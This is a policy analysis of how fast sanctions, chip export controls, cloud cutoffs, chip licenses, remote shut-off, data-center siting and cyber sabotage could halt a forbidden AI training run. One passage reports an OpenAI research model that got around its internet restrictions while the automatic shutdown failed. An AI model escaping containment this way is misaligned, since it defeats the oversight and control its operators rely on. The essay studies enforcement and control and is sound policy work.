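The best-known study of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 204 episodes between the First World War and 2000. Hufbauer and colleagues scored each episode from 1 to 4 on both how far the target gave way and how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. Seventy episodes, or 34 percent, succeeded. Sanctions that sought a modest change of policy succeeded about half the time. Those meant to weaken a rival's military potential, probably the closest category to stopping an AI project, succeeded in 9 of 29 cases.

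Even these rates may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 cases counted as successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to military force.

In that earlier edition, successful sanctions lasted just under three years on average and failed ones about eight. These averages are an imperfect measure of how long sanctions take to work, because governments lift sanctions that succeed and may leave the others in place for decades. But even a success three times faster than the average one would take about a year.

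Studies of imposed sanctions miss many of the threats that worked. Suppose governments threaten 100 states with sanctions. Forty give in at once, and sanctions on the other 60 eventually persuade 20 more. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of one-third, although the policy worked 60 times out of 100. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) found that many American disputes over trade, labor standards and the environment ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and that those disputes produced larger concessions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) includes threats among its 1,412 cases to capture such outcomes.

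Sanctions may therefore deter violations of an AI agreement better than the 34 percent suggests. But a government that has started a forbidden run has gone ahead despite the threat, like the 60 defiant states in the example, so the low success rate of imposed sanctions is a better guide to how it will respond.

Technology programs can also grow under sanctions. When the UN Security Council banned sales of nuclear equipment to Iran in December 2006, Iran was running a few hundred centrifuges. By November 2013, when it agreed to an interim limit on enrichment, it had installed about 19,000. By then, the European Union's oil embargo, which hurt Iran far more than the equipment ban, had been in force for almost 17 months.

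### How China kept getting chips

US chip controls on China are a closer case, because they target AI computing itself. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began to require licenses for chips that exceeded set levels of speed and connection bandwidth. Nvidia was selling a substitute within weeks. The A800, and later the H800, had slower connections than the banned chips but did about as many operations per second. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy most of what they wanted for another year.

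Chinese companies also stockpiled chips. In *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (2023), the Financial Times reported that four companies were buying partly because they feared new restrictions. Restrictions on the A800 and H800 followed two months later. Fourteen months after that, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained in under two months on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek had presumably bought the chips while they were legal.

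Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted that chip too in April 2025.

Smuggling of Nvidia chips grew after the best legal substitutes were no longer available. Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. By early 2024, industry sources were describing large operations, so smugglers needed only a few months to organize. Allen also cited a report that some smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

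Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. The estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000. At that rate, smugglers brought in enough chips for a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s in less than a day.

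Much of the evidence comes from a few large cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers to a front company, and say that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, and nobody has proved where the rest went. Customs records raise similar suspicions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

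Renting chips abroad avoided the need to smuggle them. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power.

### Controls that change direction

American policy changed while these channels were growing. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, about three months after imposing it, and China then restricted H20 imports. In December, President Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. The January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for that chip and its equivalents. It required exporters to have the chips tested in an independent American laboratory, and limited their shipments of each product to China to half the number they had shipped to US customers.

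Loosening a control also takes time to have an effect. The bureau approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the released records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia reportedly stopped sending H200s despite having some licenses.

Exporters may also misread a rule. From November 2023, they needed a license to sell advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In May 2025, the bureau said it would not enforce a newer set of rules, and some companies apparently took this as permission to ship to those subsidiaries. The bureau did not clear up the confusion until May 31, 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains.

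Megaspeed itself stayed off the US trade blacklist until November 23, 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes reports that the Commerce Department had stalled the listing for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Bessent and others. All these delays and reversals happened within a single government, and several governments enforcing an AI agreement together would probably have more.

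### Why a ban hardly touches a run in progress

None of these rules switched off chips that were already running. The May 2026 guidance expressly allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using and servicing their existing chips, as long as they otherwise complied with the regulations. The November rule extended the controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It gives existing providers 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A training run like Llama 3.1-405B's could be finished in that time.

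A ban could still hurt a running project if chips wore out quickly and the violator could not replace them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips caused 148 interruptions and faulty chip memory caused another 72. If every one of these failures had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3 percent of its chips. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would lose about seven chips during a 29-day run, and a few spare servers would be enough to replace them.

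The violator feels the ban when it wants a larger cluster. Suppose its holdings would have doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI found for worldwide chip sales, and a ban stops all its purchases. After t months, it has

2^(−t/9)

of the computing power it had planned to have. If a share s of its planned purchases still gets through, it has

2^(−t/9) + s × (1 − 2^(−t/9)).

The table shows how this affects a run that the violator had expected to finish in 90 days using a fixed share of its chips.

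| Months from ban to start of run | Share of planned computing power | Length of the run, no leaks | Length if a third of purchases get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 97 days | 95 days |
| 3 | 79% | 113 days | 104 days |
| 9 | 50% | 180 days | 135 days |
| 18 | 25% | 360 days | 180 days |
| 36 | 6% | 4 years | 240 days |

In its first three months, even a perfect ban delays the violator by little more than three weeks. After 18 months the delay is nine months, or three months if a third of the purchases get through. Leaks weaken long-running bans the most, because smuggled chips accumulate.

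The table probably overstates how quickly a ban would work, because a government could give its forbidden project a larger share of the chips it already has. If the project had been using a tenth of the country's computing power, raising its share to a fifth would cancel out the first nine months of the ban. That would leave less computing power for other users, and the government would have to decide how much of their work to sacrifice.

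### The effect on China's computing power and models

Estimates of the controls' effect on China are consistent with a lag of this length. In December 2026, Rhodium Group compared two policies. If the United States strictly enforced the controls against smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licenses, the gap between American and Chinese computing power would grow from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. If it instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the gap would peak at 7 times in 2027 and shrink to 5 or 3 times by 2030. Rhodium Group expects a muddle somewhere between these two scenarios.

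The effect on models is harder to isolate. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven months. Some of this gap comes from differences in spending. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

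tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that Chinese developers benefit from smuggled chips and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), both of which narrow the gap. A seven-month gap is therefore compatible with the controls having a large effect or hardly any, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

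Reports from inside two companies give more direct estimates of the delay. Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in November 2026 and missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new chip rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

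These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cutoff. They suggest that losing computing power could delay a company's next major model by about half a year. That delay would help against a long breakout, but not against a training run that will finish within a month.

In the same week as the report, Z.AI also released another product, a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let the model match others about three to four times as large. A violator that lost its supply of chips could similarly improve a model it already had.

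### Chipmaking machines and servicing

A country cut off from foreign chips can try to make its own, so the effect of a long ban depends on export controls on chipmaking machines. These controls have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on an older production process, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The report estimates that Huawei's total computing power would be only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei can make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

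Export controls on chipmaking machines work too slowly to answer a newly confirmed violation. New manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, so refusing a machine today mostly affects chips that a factory would have made years from now. The same delay makes these controls valuable before a violation, because a country that loses its imports cannot quickly replace them. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the computing gap in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows well.

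Controls on chipmaking machines also need more governments to agree. The United States restricted exports of these machines in October 2022, but Japan's matching controls took effect only in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September. Chinese chipmakers stocked up on Dutch machines in the meantime.

Withdrawing service should work sooner, because complex machines need spare parts and regular maintenance. After the October 2022 rules restricted Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, US suppliers pulled their staff out of the memory-chip maker YMTC within about a week, but YMTC kept producing chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) still lists the servicing of older lithography machines as a loophole that the United States and its allies should close. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and has an interest in tighter controls, but it is right that ending this servicing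 would reduce Chinese chip production before the machines become obsolete. However, even an immediate halt in production would not stop the chips already running in data centers.

Cutting off spare parts for the chips themselves would affect computing power most directly. At Meta's failure rate, and again counting every failure as a lost chip, a cluster without replacements would lose about 9 percent of its chips in a year, which is too few to stop a project.

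A shortage of Nvidia chips also would not make training impossible, because developers could train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips while they can get them.

### Pressure that begins before the violation

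Defenders of economic controls can accept these lags and argue that the controls should already be in place when a violation begins, because a control in force for three years has had time to work. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes 145 days on 100,000 H100s. If earlier controls had held the violator to 50,000, the run would take 290 days, and the other parties would have almost five more months to find it and respond.

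Anthropic makes a version of this argument about commercial competition. It believes tighter chip controls and action against distillation in 2026 might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If that is right, the same controls would also give the United States more time to respond to cheating.

But the controls only help if they limit the forbidden project, and a country can be short of chips overall and still have enough for one run. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. A cluster of 100,000 would be a twentieth of that. Gathering so many chips in one place would be expensive and disruptive, but a government that expected a decisive advantage might well do it. National shortages would not prevent a hidden run on 1,000 chips.

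An agreement might also require the United States to relax its chip export controls, since China would want something in return for accepting limits. Large sales in the first year would give a future violator the stock it needed. The parties could reduce this risk by releasing chips in installments, so that a government could withhold the next shipment on the day it confirmed a violation. The violator would be certain to lose that shipment and would know its size in advance.

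Such a threat is a stronger deterrent the more the violator wants the chips. China's restrictions on H20 imports in 2025 suggest that it sometimes values independence from American suppliers more than access to their chips. A threatened ban also gives a country's buyers a reason to buy early, as Chinese companies did in 2023. If the agreement tracked chip sales, the other parties could at least notice these purchases, perhaps months before the forbidden run began.

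## Operating records: how fast cloud services and chips can be shut off

An export ban leaves the violator's installed chips running, but whoever operates those chips can stop them within minutes. The other parties can therefore respond much faster if the violator rents its computing power, or if its chips need continuing permission from someone outside the project.

### How quickly an owner can stop its own jobs

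In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system that tracks jobs across its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A job that uses a model must keep requesting output from it. After a halt order, the computers running the model reject the job's next request. The order may not take effect for up to 35 seconds because these computers briefly store earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers reject every request until it works again.

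An order to refuse requests for a model's output would quickly stop reinforcement learning, which needs a constant supply of the model's attempts. It would probably not interrupt the first stage of training, which uses existing text, so staff would have to stop that training job directly.

An earlier failure at OpenAI took much longer to fix. On September 20, 2026, a research model got around its internet restrictions. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

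Three hours can matter a great deal when a model is breaking into other computers, but not much in a 29-day training run. In the earlier example, governments took 14 days to decide on a cloud cutoff and the provider took one day to carry it out. Cutting the provider's time to 35 seconds would shorten the total response from 15 days to 14.

OpenAI's figures also do not show that a state could stop a rival. OpenAI installed the system on its own computers, and its staff control it and want it to work. A government running a forbidden project could choose not to install one.

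The figures are more relevant if the violator is a company whose own government wants to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require powerful AI systems to have a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. If it became law, a foreign government with evidence against an American company could ask Washington to order a shutdown but could not order one itself.

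### Cloud customers who lost access

Cloud providers have cut off customers for political and legal reasons, and the dates are public in several cases. Each interval in the table starts at the event that prompted the cutoff, which is not always the first complaint.

| Customer | What prompted the cutoff | Cutoff | Interval | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, an American social network | Amazon's notice, January 9, 2021 | January 10, 2021 | About a day | Back online with another host after five weeks |
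| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft | EU sanctions, July 18, 2025 | July 22, 2025 | 4 days | Microsoft restored service about eight days later |
| Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit | Press report, August 6, 2025 | Announced September 25, 2025 | 50 days | The unit had already moved data elsewhere |
| Russian companies using certain business software | EU rule, December 18, 2023 | From March 20, 2024 | About 3 months | The rule had allowed time to wind down |

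Closing the accounts took little of this time. Amazon had complained to Parler about violent posts for weeks before giving notice, and it acted after the attack on the US Capitol. The Russian companies kept their software for three months because the European Union had set a grace period.

Microsoft spent most of the 50 days in the Israeli case investigating. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered an outside review nine days later and eventually disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data center. An AI developer that learned of an investigation could likewise move its checkpoints elsewhere before losing access.

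A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, takes up roughly 14 terabytes. A customer could copy it elsewhere in about three hours over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The one day's notice that Parler received would be more than enough, so to prevent copying, a provider would have to cut off the computing and freeze the stored files at the same moment, without warning. Copies that the customer had already sent elsewhere would survive.

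Finding replacement chips would take longer than copying the file. Parler needed five weeks to find ordinary web hosting, which many companies sell. Far fewer companies can offer 10,000 advanced chips connected for training. But a government that had prepared for a cutoff might have reserved chips with a second provider, and could then resume training in days.

The Nayara case shows how quickly a provider may reverse a cutoff. The EU's sanctions did not bind Nayara, an Indian company operating in India, but Microsoft apparently judged that they affected its own obligations. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on July 28, and Microsoft restored service within about two days. A provider acting on its own reading of the law may therefore restore service under pressure, and a direct government order would make the cutoff more durable.

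Customers also notice when others lose service. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. A government considering a forbidden training run has far more reason than a court to avoid depending on a foreign provider.

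### The legal path in the United States

Financial sanctions are probably the quickest American tool. The Treasury can add a foreign company to its list of blocked parties, and American firms must then stop dealing with it, usually the same day. The Treasury sometimes allows time to wind down existing business, but it would have to omit that here.

Export controls cover goods, software and technology, so they fit cloud services less well than chips. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that a provider who only rents out computing power is not exporting the computer. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent access to chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy.

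The department narrowed this opening on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data center will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such a customer after receiving its chips also needs a license. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

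Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure US export rules use for chips. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, a customer renting slightly fewer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days without triggering the rule. The rule adds up the chips in data centers that work together as one system, but a customer could still stay under the threshold by renting smaller clusters from unrelated providers and running separate experiments on them.

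An existing provider that misses the 90-day deadline would "face future export restrictions", so the threatened penalty is the loss of later chip shipments. This deadline also does not disconnect a customer on a given day.

A bill in Congress would give the department more direct control. The Remote Access Security Act would regulate remote access to controlled goods in the same way as their physical transfer, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* urges the Senate to pass it because the November rule requires a license for the hardware but not for renting it. If renting needed a license, the department could suspend that license as soon as it confirmed a violation.

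American jurisdiction has limits in either case. A US order binds American cloud companies even when their data centers are abroad, but a Malaysian or Emirati company might consult its own government first. The US government could threaten that company's chip supply, and the bureau has warned that it may also restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion. These threats could persuade a provider to cooperate, but one that wanted to finish a profitable contract could gain a few weeks by disputing jurisdiction.

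### Finding the right account

An order against a named company is useful only if the provider knows which accounts belong to it. A violator can rent through a subsidiary, a reseller or a newly formed company with no visible connection to its government. The provider then has to trace the owners before it can close the right account, which could take longer than the rest of the shutoff.

Checking customers' identities before a contract begins would allow this work to be done without time pressure. The November rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. The rule still depends on what the exporter knows about the data center's customers, and *The China syndrome* argues for a formal duty on cloud providers to verify identities. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty for American providers in January 2024.

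In January 2026, the United States began allowing case-by-case licenses for H200 chip sales to China, conditional on customer checks and safeguards against improper remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. These conditions help American officials learn who uses a Chinese data center, but if they discovered a violation there, they could not order the operator to turn off the chips.

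A provider can also look at what the account is doing. A training job keeps thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. This pattern is hard to hide from the company supplying the electricity and network, even if the customer encrypts its data. It gives the provider a short list of accounts to check, since there may be only a few dozen customers with over 1,000 chips each, but it does not reveal who those customers are.

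### Renting as a source of leverage

The United States can cut off a Chinese developer's access to chips only while the developer is renting them, so a rule that pushes Chinese companies out of foreign data centers reduces their computing power now but gives up a fast response to a later violation. Rhodium Group's comparison, described above, put the American advantage in 2027 at 12 times under strict controls and 7 times if Chinese companies could rent through American providers. In the second case, the United States would be able to close those companies' accounts.

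The better option depends on where a forbidden run would take place. If remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power, as the Institute for Progress estimates, cutting it off completely would leave the other three quarters. A government planning to cheat would put the forbidden run on domestic chips and use rented ones for ordinary work. The cutoff would then hurt the country's companies without affecting the run, unless the government moved chips from the run to replace the computing power those companies had lost.

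Rented chips would still help catch companies that cheat without their government's approval. They would also make a long breakout harder, since a violator needing 100,000 chips for five months would have to take them from its own industry.

### Checking where a chip is

Engineers have proposed three kinds of control for chips that a violator has bought: location checks, licenses that expire and remote shut-off. Location checks are the closest to being in ordinary use. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Measurements from several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

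Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. Data center operators would choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips.

A location check could show, perhaps within a day of their arrival, that chips sold to a company in Malaysia had gone somewhere else. That would let the other parties start responding sooner, but the check itself would not stop a training run. A smuggler could disconnect the chips from the internet, which would be suspicious, but chips also go offline when their owners store them, repair them or throw them away. The check would add little at a declared site, where the parties already know the location.

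### Licenses that expire

A chip could instead require a digitally signed license that expires after a set period. Its built-in software would check the license and make the chip slow down or stop once the license expired. To respond to a violation, the issuer would only have to withhold the next license. This would work even on a chip with no internet connection, because the chip would slow down or stop unless someone brought it a new license.

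The license period then determines the effect lag. Suppose a cluster's licenses last L days and expire evenly over that period. After the issuer stops renewing them, the share of chips still working falls steadily from 100 percent to zero. The violator can still do

L ÷ 2

days' worth of computing at its original speed. If more than that remains, the run stops before it finishes. The table applies this to the 29-day run on 1,000 chips.

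| License period | Computing still possible after renewals stop | Last full day on which refusing renewal would stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Half a day's worth | Day 28 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days' worth | Day 25 |
| 30 days | 15 days' worth | Day 13 |
| 90 days | 45 days' worth | None |

The calculation assumes that training continues smoothly on fewer and fewer chips. A violator that filled its cluster with recently licensed chips would get more time, up to L days. Licenses would need a secure clock, because an operator could otherwise set the time back. A permit for a fixed number of operations would not need a clock, but the violator could save unused permits for a breakout.

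Shorter licenses allow a faster response but cause more trouble in normal times. If licenses last one day, a failure at the issuer could stop every chip that depends on them by the next day, including those in hospitals and banks. OpenAI accepts a similar risk when it refuses all requests after a failure, but this stops only its own research.

Who issues the permits matters as much as how long they last. If both countries must sign each renewal, either can stop the other's chips by doing nothing. The draft agreement lets a suspect veto any response, but a suspect could not veto this one. A hostile country could also use this power to stop lawful work. If only one country has to sign, it can use the permits against the other, which then has little reason to buy the chips.

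Licenses of this kind are still a research proposal for AI chips, and Baker and colleagues' doubts about checks built into chips apply to them too. A state that owns a chip can open it, study it and try to change its software for as long as it likes. It could also secretly test a bypass on a few chips, and the issuer might not learn that the control no longer worked until after it had refused to renew a license.

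### Turning chips off remotely

A shut-off command would be faster than waiting for a license to expire, and other industries have used one. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the machines would not start because someone had locked them remotely, and that the people holding them were looking for experts to bypass the lock. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. No public test has shown how well a remote shut-off would work against a government that expected it.

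Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that hackers could exploit a hidden way to disable a chip, and that owners should be able to choose and control any software that monitors their chips. His argument about hackers is strongest against a single secret key that works on millions of chips, because a thief could use it to shut down a large part of the world's computing. The multi-party approval that Baker and colleagues suggest would reduce this risk.

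In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shut-off. Nvidia denied that the chip had such a feature. If suspicion alone can discourage sales, an openly declared American shut-off switch would probably push Chinese buyers toward Huawei's chips, which the United States could not shut off remotely.

A violator could also avoid the command by disconnecting the site from the internet, since training does not need a connection once the data and software are in place. The strongest design would combine a remote command with a short-term license, so that a connected chip would stop in seconds and a disconnected one within days.

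Both controls would work only on chips that makers had built or updated to include them. At the failure rate estimated from Meta's training run, at least three quarters of a stock of older chips would still work after three years. They would be slower than new chips, but fast enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Plan A: siting computers within reach

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a way around some of these technical problems. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence by about ten years, and each country puts its new computers where the other can reach them. Each could then respond to a violation without relying on a secret switch or a cooperative cloud company.

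If the other party's people could get to a site's main power switch, carrying out a shutdown would take minutes or hours, and training would stop as soon as the power was cut. A government could also inspect the equipment in peacetime and practice turning it off. A hidden bypass inside a chip would not prevent the shutdown, because the chip would have no electricity.

The arrangement would become more effective as new chips made up more of each country's computing power. If that computing power doubled every nine months and all the new chips went to reachable sites, those sites would hold half the total after nine months, three quarters after 18 months and 94 percent after three years. A violator that lost them would keep only the chips it had at the start.

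Those chips might be enough for a forbidden training run, since a twentieth of what China had at the end of 2025 could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. Siting would therefore work better against a breakout that needed most of a country's computing power than against a smaller forbidden run. The parties could address this by moving or dismantling old chips, but each would have to trust the other's count of them.

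If each country can reach the other's computers, a violator could also shut down the other country's sites on the day it began its own run. Both would then have only the chips they had kept at home, and the country with more of these would have the advantage. By Rhodium Group's figures, the United States currently has about six times China's computing power, so China might reasonably demand that the United States move a larger share of its existing chips before accepting the plan.

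Both countries could put their new data centers in a neutral third country, which could keep either side from moving first. The host's staff would control the power and turn it off when either side presented the kind of evidence both had agreed on. The host would need enough protection to resist threats from both. It would also gain considerable influence over the world's AI supply, which the two largest military powers might not want to give it.

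Neither country could make this arrangement after confirming a violation, because building a large data center takes a year or more and the violator would have no reason to place its forbidden project there. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s in a government building, with its own power supply, would have no cloud account to close, no permit to withhold and no foreign technician on site to switch it off.

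## Known sabotage operations: whether a cyberattack could stop a run in time

Sabotage does not require a cloud provider's help or a switch inside the chip, so it might work even against a cluster that the violator owns. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on sabotage. They argue that if a great power tries to build AI far more capable than people, threatened rivals will disable the project, because the builder might use the AI to dominate them or might lose control of it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already exists because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

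Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that begins with espionage. Covert sabotage comes next, such as stealing a model or secretly making its training go badly, followed by open cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They rank these actions by severity, not speed, and do not estimate how long any of them would take.

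In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a project, because its owner could move the training elsewhere or rebuild the site. A reply to their article says that a project in which thousands of AI systems automate AI research would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. That may be true of a long breakout, but a 29-day run would give rivals less time.

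### Stuxnet: years of preparation for a partial setback

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI training to Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reported that the United States began the campaign under President Bush and President Obama accelerated it from his first months in office. Forensic evidence suggests that Stuxnet took about five years to develop. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that an earlier version was apparently active by late 2007.

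The best-known damage came in late 2009 or early 2010, when Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not prove it. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak, and up to 10 percent of them broke in an ordinary year. In a few months, Iran lost about as many centrifuges as it would have lost in 14 months at the 10 percent rate.

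Enrichment continued anyway, and the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed higher for months. The damaged section took longer to recover, and nearly 1,000 of its centrifuges were still idle in August 2010. The plant also needed more raw material for each kilogram of enriched uranium, though Albright and colleagues could not tell whether Stuxnet was the reason.

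Estimates of the time Iran lost differ widely. Internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years, according to The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, but some experts inside and outside the government were skeptical because enrichment had recovered. A later analysis by Albright and colleagues, described in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), concluded that the attack had slowed the program without stopping the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. Part of the disagreement may come from what people counted, since Iran could have lost many months of planned expansion while its existing centrifuges kept producing.

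Stuxnet's code scheduled attacks of 15 minutes to about an hour, with about 27 days between them. The software first had to reach control systems that had no internet connection, which Albright and colleagues think could have taken months. A saboteur who kept to the same schedule would strike a 29-day training run once or twice. More frequent attacks would do more damage during the run, but the victim would be more likely to notice them.

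### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that covert cyber operations usually face this kind of trade-off. He compares operations on three measures. Speed is the time from the start of preparations to the effect. Intensity depends on how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's ability to make the system do what they intend and nothing else.

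Improving one of these tends to worsen the other two, because hackers have to work secretly inside a system that someone else designed. They need time to learn how it works, and if they hurry they make mistakes. The more computers they affect, the more likely it is that somebody will discover them, and the victim can then remove the malicious software and fix the weakness that let it in.

Maschmeyer tested the argument on five operations against Ukraine that experts attribute to Russia. The attackers had unusual advantages, including a shared language, spies in Ukrainian institutions and Russian technology in Ukrainian industry. The table lists the four operations for which Maschmeyer reports how long the effect lasted.

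| Operation | Time from start to effect | How long the disruption lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Up to 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting, because it destroyed data |

The fastest operation took three months, which is too slow to stop a 29-day run if preparations begin when the violation is confirmed. It also failed, disrupting the election commission's computers four days before a presidential election, but the commission restored them from backups and the vote went ahead. The 2015 attack cut off electricity to 230,000 people until the power companies used a simple switch to restore it.

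NotPetya did much more damage, but its creators lost control of it and it spread around the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. According to Wired, Maersk could restore a vital part of its network only because one office, in Ghana, had been offline during the attack and still had a good copy of the data. Maersk had no warning, but a government running a forbidden project would expect sabotage and could keep offline copies on purpose.

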